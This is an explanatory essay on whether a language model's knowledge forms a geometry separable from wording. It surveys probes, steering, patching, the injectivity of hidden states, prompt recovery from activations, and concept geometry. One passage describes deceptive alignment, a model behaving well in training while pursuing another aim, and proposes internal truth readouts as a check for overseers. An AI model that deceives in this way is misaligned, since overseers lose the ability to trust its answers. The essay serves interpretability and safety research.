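# Whether a language model's knowledge is a geometry separable from wording, and what a stored "truth space" would need

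## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Between input and output, it works entirely on long lists of numbers, which researchers can record and study as points in a space. Some people think the model's knowledge is stored there, with concepts, relations and facts kept as a geometry of distances, directions and shapes, and that words matter only for input and output. If they are right, someone might extract the geometry from the model, store it as a "truth space", and attach English, French or any other language to express it.

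Five short sentences serve as a running example.

| Sentence | Compared with the first sentence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | – | yes |
| France's capital city is Paris. | other wording, same content | yes |
| Paris est la capitale de la France. | other language, same content | yes |
| Paris is not the capital of France. | one word added, opposite content | no |
| Rome is the capital of France. | one word changed, different content | no |

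The two false sentences are the closest to "Paris is the capital of France" in spelling, and the French translation is far away. A geometry of content would have to place the translation close to the original and the false sentences farther away.

### From text to the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, ideally with most of the probability on "Berlin". To write a longer text, the model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input and runs again.

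What happens in between goes roughly like this, following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

1. Each token picks out one row of a learned table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers. In LLaMA-13B, the open model behind the online charts of Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth*, the vectors have 5,120 numbers each.
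2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms every position separately. Both add their output to the vector already there.
3. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another learned table, the unembedding matrix. That gives one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

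The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state, or activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state after layer n is

hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + F₁) + (A₂ + F₂) + … + (Aₙ + Fₙ)

where h₀ is the token's own vector from the table and A and F are what attention and the feed-forward network add at each layer.

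This arithmetic constrains the hypothesis a little. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of France" is the same whatever words come next. A state for the whole sentence therefore has to come from the last token or later. The word's own vector h₀ also stays in the sum. Later layers can cancel it by adding its opposite, but the architecture doesn't force them to, so we have to measure whether the states in the middle layers are free of wording.

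Hidden states also differ from weights. The weights are the learned numbers in the tables and layers, and they are stored in a file. Hidden states exist only while the model runs and change with every input.

### Who holds the hypothesis

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, states the hypothesis about as boldly as anyone in his 2025 essay *LLMs and Beyond*. He thinks that people who describe models as token predictors mistake the training objective for the result. He focuses instead on the space of hidden states, which he calls "latent space". In his account, meaning is "encoded in geometry" there, with concepts as directions, categories as clusters, and reasoning as a series of transformations of vectors. He calls the vectors in the middle of the model wordless and says they become tokens again only at the output layer. He likewise explains translation as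 a mapping from one language into latent space and then out into another.

Drexler also calculates that a 4,096-dimensional space can hold more than 10²⁰ vectors with no two having a cosine similarity above 0.15 (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction). Capacity is therefore no objection to the hypothesis, but the calculation doesn't show what models actually put in that space.

Another version of the hypothesis emphasizes manifolds, which are curved surfaces that look flat from close up, as the Earth does on a city map. In *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), the interpretability research company Goodfire argues that the geometry mirrors the structure of the world because the training data carry that structure. For instance, the months of the year lie on a loop in language models. In the forum post *The future of interpretability is geometric*, an advocate of this approach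 calls the evidence for it strong but not yet conclusive.

The most mathematical version is in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), which models hidden states as points on one smooth surface and defines an "expressibility gap" as the share of that surface where no token in the vocabulary is a confident choice. This nearly formalizes the claim that models hold more than words can express. But the gap measures only single-token choices, and a sentence can convey much that no single token does.

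The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a popular version of the hypothesis in *Latent Space as a New Medium*. He marvels that a file of several hundred gigabytes can hold a significant part of what humans collectively know, and he calls that compressed knowledge "latent space". The file, however, contains weights, while Drexler's latent space consists of hidden states. The two are easy to confuse, but extracting one would be very different from extracting the other.

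Drexler is as firm as anyone about wordless meaning, but he stops well short of claiming that current models contain a truth space ready to be extracted. He describes their knowledge as locked up in opaque blocks of billions of parameters, and says the models cannot reliably tell well-grounded knowledge from speculation, so he proposes building new stores of latent vectors outside the model.

### What "truth space" means, and why it matters

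The nearest established technical term to "truth space" is "truth subspace", which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses for a low-dimensional region of the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. A truth subspace would sort the five example sentences into three true and two false. Someone without a candidate sentence to test could not use it alone to find the capital of France.

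A truth space is a proposed store of concepts, relations and facts, represented as a geometry and kept separate from any language. A system must be able to retrieve an answer from it and then put that answer into words.

One practical reason for interest in this question is that a model's outputs are an imperfect guide to what it "believes", meaning which statements its internal states represent as true. Barez and colleagues argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. If hidden states marked "Rome is the capital of France" as false in every wording and language, an overseer could compare a model's answers with that mark. If the mark changed with the phrasing, the comparison would fail on the unusual phrasings where the overseer needs it.

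### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. For example, they might train one on the states for true and false statements about cities, then test it on new statements. A probe's success shows that the information can be decoded from the states, but not that the model uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

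People take different risks after a gain or loss on paper than after one they have settled, or "realized." In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, represents that difference. Its hidden states at layer 18 separated paper from realized situations, including in new prompts. But when Walsh and Barkett pushed the states along the direction that separated the two situations, the median change in the model's bets was zero at all five strengths they tried.

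The model may still use the distinction. In a side test where it only had to label each situation, a push along a closely related direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%. Perhaps pushing along the direction is a poor way to change any of the model's behavior, and the model uses the same information in another form.

That push is an example of steering. Researchers usually compute a steering vector by averaging the hidden states for one kind of text, such as true statements, and subtracting the average for a contrasting kind, such as false ones. They then add the vector to the hidden states as the model runs. If the output changes as intended, the vector works for steering, but this does not prove that the model itself represents the concept along that vector.

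*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason in a line of algebra. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in the hidden state into a change in the output scores. Take a steering vector v and any other vector w with Jw = 0. Then

J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w steers just as v does, to a first approximation. Many different vectors therefore pass the same test, and the test cannot single out the model's own.

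A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Goodfire trained a toy model to predict images of a car in a valley and found that the states for the car's positions lay along a curve. Moving a state along the curve moved the car smoothly, but moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the picture, even though the model clearly represented position.

Patching means replacing a hidden state in one run with the state from another run. For example, a researcher runs a model on "Paris is the capital of" and, separately, on "Rome is the capital of", then replaces the hidden state at "Rome" with the one at "Paris" from the same layer. If the answer switches from Italy to France, the copied state was enough to switch it under those conditions, though the model may still have another route to that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation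 patching*, recommend considering both directions. Restoring a state from the intact run tests whether it is sufficient, and corrupting that state in the intact run tests whether it is necessary.

Researchers can also patch one direction and leave the rest of the state alone, but the result can be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a direction can combine two unrelated components, one that differs between the two inputs but has no effect downstream, and one that can change the output. Patching that direction changes the answer even though the model does not normally compute the answer that way.

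Papers often describe their results in ways that obscure these limits. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to the findings. For example, "encodes" can mean that a probe can read something or that the model relies on it.

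### The argument in five premises

The hypothesis combines several claims, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest. The argument is as follows.

1. *A model encodes concepts and relations as geometry.* Paris, France and the relation "capital of" would each correspond to some direction, distance or shape in the hidden states. (The version with straight directions is the linear representation hypothesis, the subject of Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.) If this is false, there is no geometry of knowledge to extract. The model might still answer every question about capitals correctly, through computations that no map of points captures.

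2. *That geometry does not depend on wording.* The same readout should come from "Paris is the capital of France", its paraphrase and its French translation. Otherwise the store would fill up with separate entries for separate phrasings, and language would be part of what it holds instead of a layer on top.

3. *The geometry marks what is true.* Something in the hidden states should set "Paris is the capital of France" apart from its negation and from "Rome is the capital of France". If nothing does, the result is a space of meanings. That could be useful, but the claim about Rome is perfectly meaningful and would have its place there like any other, so somebody outside the model would have to say which entries are true.

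4. *The facts are stored in the geometry.* When a model completes "The capital of France is", a hidden state arises from which one can read "Paris". The fact might nonetheless reside in the weights, with the hidden state as the temporary product of a lookup; Barez and colleagues note that the feed-forward networks often do the work of retrieving facts. In that case a collection of hidden states is a record of the questions somebody thought to ask. Answering a new question would take the weights as well, which means most of the model.

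5. *Different models share the geometry.* If each model arranges Paris, Rome and France in its own way, a store from one model is unreadable to the next without a translation between them. It could still serve the model it came from. But "the" truth space would become one space per model, and nobody could point to agreement between models as a sign that the geometry reflects the world.

The conclusion is that someone can extract this geometry and store it, with language as a layer for expressing it. The premises alone don't quite establish this, because a hidden state affects an answer only through the layers that read it. A stored copy would also need a reader, and if that reader needs a language model's own layers, much of the model would have to be kept with the stored geometry.

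## What it would mean to separate content from wording

The argument's second premise is that the geometry of a model's knowledge does not depend on wording. Testing this requires first deciding which sentences have the same content and how completely a hidden state must separate that content from the wording.

### When two sentences have the same content

A German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white" have said the same thing. Philosophers call that thing a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions*, those who believe in propositions mostly agree about their role: they are what is true or false, and what people believe or doubt. There is much less agreement about what they are. Crawford (2005), in *Propositions*, surveys three theories:

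- A proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a world is a way things could have been. "Snow is white" expresses the set of worlds in which snow is white.
- A proposition is a structure made of the things the sentence is about (the Russellian theory). "Jason loves Patty" expresses a structure that contains Jason, the relation of loving, and Patty.
- A proposition is a structure made of senses, which are ways of thinking about those things (the Fregean theory, after the logician Gottlob Frege).

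They give different verdicts on some ordinary pairs of sentences.

| Pair | Possible worlds | Structure of things | Structure of senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Snow is white" / "Schnee ist weiss" | same | same | same |
| "Jason loves Patty" / "Patty is loved by Jason" | same | disputable | disputable |
| "Hesperus is Hesperus" / "Hesperus is Phosphorus" | same | same | different |
| "Bachelors are unmarried" / "Brothers are male siblings" | same | different | different |
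| "I was insulted yesterday", from two speakers | different | different | different |

The active and passive sentences about Jason and Patty are true in exactly the same worlds. But structured theories hold that a proposition has a structure similar to that of its sentence, and the passive sentence puts Patty first, so the two sentences seem to express different propositions. A structured theorist can reply that both sentences have the same underlying grammar, but that is an extra claim about language.

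"Hesperus" is a name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. Frege pointed out that "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery in astronomy. If the names pick out the same planet in every possible world, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued for ordinary names, the two sentences are true in the same worlds. They are also about the same things, so only their senses can distinguish them.

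When astronomers discovered that the morning star is the evening star, they learned more than a fact about words. The lecture notes *Frege* use the example of Otto, who speaks German but no English. Otto knows that the morning star is the evening star, but he doesn't know that the English phrases "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same object. So his knowledge isn't about English, and the difference Frege noticed remains after translation. A truth space with a single entry for Venus would represent the right planet but not what the astronomers discovered about it.

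The possible-worlds theory has a bigger problem with mathematics. Every true mathematical sentence is true in all possible worlds, so on this theory they all express the same proposition. Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 would then also believe that there is no greatest natural number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains that philosophers call distinctions between contents that are true in the same worlds "hyperintensional". A truth space would need such distinctions to be useful for mathematics, because without them all its theorems would be stored at the same point.

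Indexicals, which are words like "I", "now" and "yesterday", cause the opposite problem, because one sentence can have many contents. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* (2001), Fred and Wilma both utter "I am female" and say different things. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan imagines saying "I was insulted yesterday". The content is roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on April 20, 1973, and anyone could express it on any day by using his name and the date. Kaplan uses a sentence's "character" to mean the rule that determines its content from the speaker and the time.

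A language model that receives only the words "I was insulted yesterday" computes the same hidden state no matter who typed them or when. That state can capture what Kaplan calls the sentence's character, but to represent what he calls its content, the model would need the speaker and date in its prompt. The content of "It's raining" may also include a place, even though no word in the sentence mentions one.

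The pun "The bicycle fell over because it was two-tired" works because "two-tired" sounds like "too tired" in English. A French translator has to choose between "two tyres" (*deux pneus*) and "too tired" (*trop fatigué*), and either choice keeps one of the two propositions but loses the joke. Claims about spelling also depend on the exact words. "'London' has six letters" is true, but it becomes false if a translator replaces the name inside the quotation marks with "Londres", which has seven. In both cases the words are part of the content, so a truth space that covered puns and spelling would have to store some words.

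A researcher who calls a rewording "meaning-preserving" therefore assumes that the speaker, time and place stay fixed, and that emphasis, wordplay and ways of thinking about an object don't count. The researcher also assumes a standard for sameness, either truth in the same circumstances or something finer. These assumptions matter little for "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital city is Paris". In harder cases, when two supposedly equivalent sentences get different hidden states, the hidden states may reflect a real difference in content that the researcher chose to ignore.

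### Four grades of separation

Suppose we have decided which sentences have the same content. Let h(c, f) be the hidden state a model computes for content c in form f, such as a particular phrasing or language. "The model separates content from form" could mean at least four things.

1. *Decodable.* A probe can recover c from h(c, f) on some collection of sentences. It may rely on different cues in different phrasings.
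2. *Invariant.* One fixed readout r gives the same result in every form, so r(h(c, f)) = r(h(c, f′)), and it gives different results for different contents. (Otherwise a readout that always returned zero would qualify.)
3. *Additive.* The state is a sum of a content vector and a form vector, h = c(content) + f(form), with no interaction between the two.
4. *Used alone.* When the model's later layers choose an answer, they use the content part and ignore the form part.

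Different aims require different grades of separation. Checking a model's answers against its internal states requires an invariant readout. Storing content vectors and adding a "French vector" to express them in French requires additivity. The claim that the model itself thinks without language requires its own layers to use only the content part. But a model that answers a French question in French must use the form for something, so a more sensible version of the claim is that form affects how the model words an answer but not which fact it gives. One way to test this is to patch hidden states from a run in one language into a run in another.

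Additivity doesn't guarantee that content can be read out independently of wording. Suppose a state is a single number, the sum of a value for the fact (0 for the first, 1 for the second) and a value for the language (0 for English, 1 for French). The first fact in French and the second fact in English both give 1, so they can't be told apart from the state. For a linear readout to work, the content vectors must also differ in some direction in which the form vectors do not.

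### Two facts in two languages

Here is a small example with states of three numbers each.

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | h₁₁ = (1, 0, 0) | h₁₂ = (1, 1, 0) |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | h₂₁ = (−1, 0, 0) | h₂₂ = (−1, 1, 0) |

The first number gives the fact and the second gives the language. To test for additivity, compute the interaction:

h₁₁ − h₁₂ − h₂₁ + h₂₂ = (1 − 1 + 1 − 1, 0 − 1 − 0 + 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0)

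If each state is a content vector plus a form vector, every vector in this sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the interaction is zero. Conversely, if the interaction is zero, the step from English to French is the same for both facts, here (0, 1, 0), and can serve as the form vector for French. With more facts and languages, the interaction must be zero in every 2×2 block of facts and languages.

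If the last state changes to (−1, 1, 0.8), the interaction becomes (0, 0, 0.8), so the states are no longer additive. But the first number is still 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome in both languages, so a readout of that number is still invariant.

The 0.8 makes no difference when identifying the fact, but it can matter when building a new state. Adding the French vector from the Paris sentences to the English state for Rome gives (−1, 1, 0), which misses the real French state for Rome by 0.8. If the model's later layers use the third number, for example to choose the right French preposition, the built state could produce bad French or a wrong answer.

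In a real model the interaction will never be exactly zero. Researchers would have to test many facts and compare the size of the interaction with the differences between facts and between languages, which are 2 and 1 in this example.

### Why a whole state cannot be free of wording

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, the map from a prompt to its last-token hidden state is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same state. Paraphrases and translations therefore almost never share a hidden state, as they would under one reading of Drexler's description of the vectors in the middle of a model as wordless.

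The proof has three steps. Let θ stand for all the model's weights and r(s; θ) for the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s. For two different prompts s and s′, define

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide.

First, the model consists of operations such as multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions. These are real-analytic, meaning that they equal a power series near any point, so g is real-analytic too. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues need just one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different states to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ at the last token, they choose weights that make the state that token's vector plus its position vector. If the prompts differ earlier, they set an attention head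 to copy the first mismatched token to the end.

Second, training starts from random weights. Weights drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the sets for all pairs of prompts together have no volume.

Third, a gradient descent step can stretch and bend regions of weight space, but it can't collapse a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume. So after any finite number of steps, the weights are still outside the collision set with probability 1.

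The theorem assumes smooth activation functions such as GELU, a finite context length, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It's easy to break injectivity deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same vector in the input table. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately, including the middle layers that Drexler had in mind. Von Strauss notes that the formal proof doesn't cover clipped gradients, low-precision training, or ReLU, a common activation function with a kink in it. Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, so the possible weights form a grid, and the argument about volumes holds only for an idealized model whose weights are real numbers.

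The experiments therefore matter for real models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They searched more than 343 billion pairs per model, by their count, and again found no collisions.

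Rounding can create some. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 bits, including Llama-3.1-70B. von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, in Llama-3 and Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. He saw no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also proves that rounding every coordinate to multiples of δ cannot merge any states if

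δ < m / √d

where m is the smallest distance between two states and d is the number of coordinates. For the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 coordinates and the distance of 0.620 above, that gives 0.620 / 64, or about 0.01. Someone might hope to remove the wording by rounding more coarsely than this. But rounding tends to merge states that are close together, and those may be "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation just as well as two paraphrases.

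The theorem implies that a whole hidden state cannot be independent of wording. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation get different states, even in a model with random weights that has learned nothing. Injectivity is therefore not evidence that a model understands or knows anything.

The theorem allows an invariant readout. In the example with Paris and Rome, all four states are different, so the map is injective, but the first number doesn't change with the language. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between states, so paraphrases could lie very close together and still be distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues suspected overlapping content in the five pairs of prompts with the most similar states.

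### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one, say "Paris", reproduces that state. It then keeps "Paris" fixed and tries second tokens until "Paris is" reproduces the second state, and so on to the end. In the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to try promising tokens first.

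On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts exactly. Each was 20 tokens long, and some were random strings of tokens. It took 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds for trying tokens in random order. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

This is strong evidence that a sequence of hidden states contains its text, so anyone who stores such sequences is in effect storing what the user typed. It is weaker evidence about the last state, which would have to represent a whole sentence in a truth space. The theorem implies that the last state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the text from that state.

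Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), using the final-layer states of GPT-2 Small, again at every position. Their method adjusts a vector, which need not match any token, until the model's state is close to the target, and only then looks for tokens near that vector. SIPIT instead checks an actual token at every step. On 10-token prompts from web pages, their method recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens.

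The errors were mostly common function words, while content words came out almost perfectly. This pattern comes from the search method and doesn't support the hypothesis that the model keeps content and discards grammar. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran both methods on the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them, so the states still contained the function words. The vectors for function words are crowded together in the input table, which makes it easy for the search to stop at a neighbour.

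### Removing wording from a state

If hidden states encode wording, researchers could try to remove it. Linear concept erasure methods change hidden states so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen property, such as the language of the text. In the simplest version, a researcher computes the average state for English sentences and the average state for French ones, then removes the direction between the two averages from every state.

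In the additive version of the example, the English average is (0, 0, 0) and the French average is (0, 1, 0). Removing the direction between them sets the second number to zero. Both Paris states become (1, 0, 0) and both Rome states become (−1, 0, 0), so the states no longer differ by language.

With the interaction of 0.8, the French average is (0, 1, 0.4). Removing the direction (0, 1, 0.4) gives

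| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.14, −0.34) |
| Rome | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, −0.14, 0.34) |

Both languages now have the same average, so no flat boundary can put the English states on one side and the French ones on the other. But a nonlinear rule can still easily identify the language, by labeling the text English if the third number is zero. Linear erasure prevents linear probes from detecting the language, but a model's later layers are nonlinear and may still detect it.

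Erasure can also destroy content. Suppose the researcher's French sentences were all about Paris and the English ones all about Rome. The difference between the averages would be (1, 1, 0) − (−1, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0), which mixes language with fact. Removing that direction sends both states to (−0.2, 0.4, 0), so the two facts become indistinguishable. A researcher who wants to erase only wording therefore needs examples of each content in each wording, as in the 2×2 table.

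Researchers can also use erasure to experiment on the model, by removing the language direction at one layer and letting the remaining layers run. If the model then gives worse answers about capitals, the later layers probably used something that the erasure removed.

### Why a successful probe may prove little

If the mapping from prompts to hidden states is injective, a hidden state identifies its prompt, and a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything that follows from that prompt. Decodability alone is therefore almost no evidence that the model holds the knowledge being decoded. In principle, the probe could reconstruct "Rome is the capital of France" from the hidden state and output "false" using facts learned during its own training, so the knowledge behind the answer would be in the probe.

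Researchers usually respond by using only simple probes, above all linear ones. But even a linear probe can memorize. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, it can fit any labels on 4,097 states, as long as the states have no special alignment. Belinkov's review of probing covers a common safeguard, the control task. For a probe that sorts cities by continent, the researcher might give each city a random label, the same one every time the city appears, and train a second probe of the same kind to predict it. Nothing in the model could correspond to these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing cities. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's score is only weak evidence that the model represents continents.

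A control task can reveal memorization but not whether a probe has learned the wrong property. If every true sentence in a dataset uses one phrasing and every false sentence uses another, a probe that detects phrasing will appear to detect truth and will easily outperform a control with random labels.

This is the main worry about *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025). Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues ran scientific abstracts from six fields through 11 open models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a Mistral model with 24 billion. For each pair of fields, they looked for a flat boundary that completely separated the two fields' last-token states. In the late layers of Llama 3.1-8B and the largest Mistral model, such a boundary existed for all 15 pairs. In the smallest GPT-2, it existed for none, although the best boundaries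 still sorted 96.7% of abstracts correctly on average.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. Saglam and colleagues left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because so few points are trivially separable in such large spaces. The remaining pairs each have more than 31,000 abstracts, and no model has more than 5,120 dimensions. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat boundary can almost never separate randomly labeled points once their number is well above twice the number of dimensions, which is at most 10,240 here. A flat boundary would therefore almost certainly have failed to separate the abstracts in a control with shuffled labels.

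Vocabulary is harder to rule out. Biologists write about genomes and physicists write about quarks, so a probe could separate the fields by detecting such words, without any representation of what the abstracts claim. Saglam and colleagues tested this by masking words that are rare in general English, starting with the rarest. At a masking threshold of 10%, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer separable. The other pairs remained largely separable until a threshold of 50% to 60%. Saglam and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over implicit cues such as sentence structure and typical phrasing.

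That conclusion fits poorly with the hypothesis, since sentence structure and phrasing are surface form. The masking also misses some field-specific vocabulary because, as Saglam and colleagues acknowledge, a word can be common overall and still belong mainly to one field. If abstracts in one field contain more rare words, they will also contain more blanks, and a probe could identify the field by counting them.

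Another of their experiments shows how little linear separability tells us about content. They gave chat models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to think step by step. The two sets of states were linearly separable even more often than those for different scientific fields. But the instruction was always the same sentence of about 15 tokens, so a probe could separate the sets perfectly just by detecting it.

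A better test of topic would first train the same classifier on plain word counts, to see how much the hidden states add. It would then use texts that keep the topic but change the vocabulary, such as the biology abstracts rewritten for children or translated into French, and check whether the boundary found on the originals still sorts the new hidden states correctly. If it did, that would be evidence of an invariant readout for topic. But topic is much less than the content of a sentence, since "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France" have the same topic and make different claims.

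## How hidden states encode concepts and relations

The argument's first premise is that a model encodes concepts and relations as geometry. In the simplest case, every concept would have its own direction in the hidden states. A direction represents contrasts such as male and female fairly well, but months and years need curves, and neither a direction nor a curve is enough for relations such as "capital of".

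### Concepts as directions

In slides on the linear representation hypothesis, Park and colleagues distinguish three things people mean by "linear":

- *Subspace.* The step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
- *Measurement.* A linear probe can read the concept, such as whether a text is in English or French.
- *Intervention.* Adding a vector changes the concept in the output, for example from "king" to "queen".

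Linear probing and steering are not obviously related. In the conference poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept's direction among the vectors of output words, called unembedding vectors, and prove that it is connected to linear probing. They also define a direction among the hidden states of contexts and prove that it is connected to steering. To compute the unembedding direction for gender, they take pairs of words that differ only in gender, subtract one word's vector from the other's, and average the differences. A steering direction must also leave other concepts unchanged, so turning "king" into "queen" shouldn't make French words more likely.

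Angles are a problem for this hypothesis. Write λ for the final hidden state and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of an output word y, so that the word's score is λᵀγ(y). Now take any invertible matrix A, replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y), and replace every λ with A⁻ᵀλ. The scores don't change:

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ

Subtracting the same vector from every γ(y) also leaves the outputs unchanged, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax. So the outputs don't determine the coordinates or the angles that depend on them. For example, suppose the gender direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), which puts them 45 degrees apart. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) leaves the gender direction at (1, 0) and sends the language direction to (0, 1). The two directions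 are now perpendicular, but the model gives exactly the same answers.

An inner product is a rule for computing lengths and angles. Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product" that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, like gender and language in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". This inner product also puts output words and contexts into one shared space, so a probe's direction and a steering direction can be the same vector.

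Perpendicular directions need careful interpretation, because some inner product makes any set of linearly independent directions perpendicular, even random ones. Park and colleagues avoid fitting the inner product to the concepts one by one by estimating it from the spread of all the unembedding vectors in the vocabulary. Even then, perpendicular directions are good evidence only if unrelated or arbitrary groups of words do not show them.

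### Categories and hierarchies

Unlike "male", "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues therefore extend the theory from directions to vectors with a definite length, so that a feature such as "is an animal" has its own vector. A category with several members becomes a polytope, a solid with flat faces, with the members at its corners.

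In the theory, the vector for a specific concept in a hierarchy equals the vector for the general concept plus a perpendicular refinement. In two dimensions, "animal" could be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "fish" (2, −1). The dot product of "bird" and "animal" is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4, and the dot product of "fish" and "animal" is also 4. Moving from "bird" to "fish" adds (0, −2), which changes the kind of animal but not the dot product with "animal". Park and colleagues report that estimates for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, agree with the theory in the open models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

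The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular vectors and polytopes show up practically everywhere, even where they should not. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so four category vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions will almost always form one. Random directions in such a space are also nearly perpendicular. The theory also predicts that intervening to move from "bird" to "fish" leaves "animal" unchanged. This prediction is more informative because a random arrangement gives no reason to expect it.

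### Circles and curves

The best-known exceptions to one direction per concept are the days of the week and the months. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that their representations are arranged in circles. A single direction can't capture the cycle of months because it would put January and December at opposite ends of a line, although they are neighbours.

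Months can be placed on a circle, with month number k at (cos 30k°, sin 30k°). Each month is the same distance from the next, including December from January, and "five months later" is a rotation by 150 degrees. One coordinate alone can't distinguish all the months. For example, February and October have the same cosine.

A circle still lies in a flat plane, so a linear readout with two outputs can recover it. Whether the circle refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that there is a family of such hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. A circle and a stretched ellipse count as the same shape if any invertible matrix is allowed, as in the argument about angles above, but not if only rotations are allowed.

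If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle with radius 1, the straight line from January to February has length 0.52, and the one from January to July has length 2. July is six times as far from January as February is in months, but only 3.9 times as far in a straight line. Measured along the circle, the ratio is exactly six. More generally, if equal small steps in a concept move the hidden state by equal small amounts, the length of the curve between two states is proportional to the distance between the two concepts, however much the curve bends.

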